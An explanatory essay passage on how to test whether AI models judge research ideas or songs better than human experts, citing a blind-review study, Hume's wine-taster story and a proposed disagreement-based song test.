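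Zhong and colleagues tested whether models' unusual ideas might be good ones that people have overlooked. Experts reviewed AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which, and they gave the worst reviews to the AI proposals that matched no human paper. This result gives no reason to think that the models had found neglected opportunities, although the reviewers could share their field's blind spots. Experts can be wrong about new styles, as critics were when they mocked the first Impressionist exhibition in 1874.

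### How a model could show better taste

A test that uses experts' verdicts as the correct answers can't show that a model has better taste than those experts. If the model noticed a flaw they had all missed, its verdict would count as an error. In Hume's story, two wine tasters were mocked for detecting iron and leather in a wine, and they could prove their critics wrong only because someone emptied the cask and found a key on a leather thong.

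For research ideas, the equivalent is to carry out the project. Zhong and colleagues cite work in which experts at first rated AI-generated ideas higher than people's, but the gap narrowed once researchers had carried out the ideas.

A better test would focus on cases where the model and the experts disagree. A record company could take 200 pairs of songs in which its model and its producers picked different songs, and give both songs in each pair to a new group of producers without revealing who had picked which. After listening to the songs for a month, the new producers would say which they thought was better. If they agreed with the model on 120 of the 200 pairs, the result would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the company would have some evidence that its model judged songs better than its producers did on first impression.
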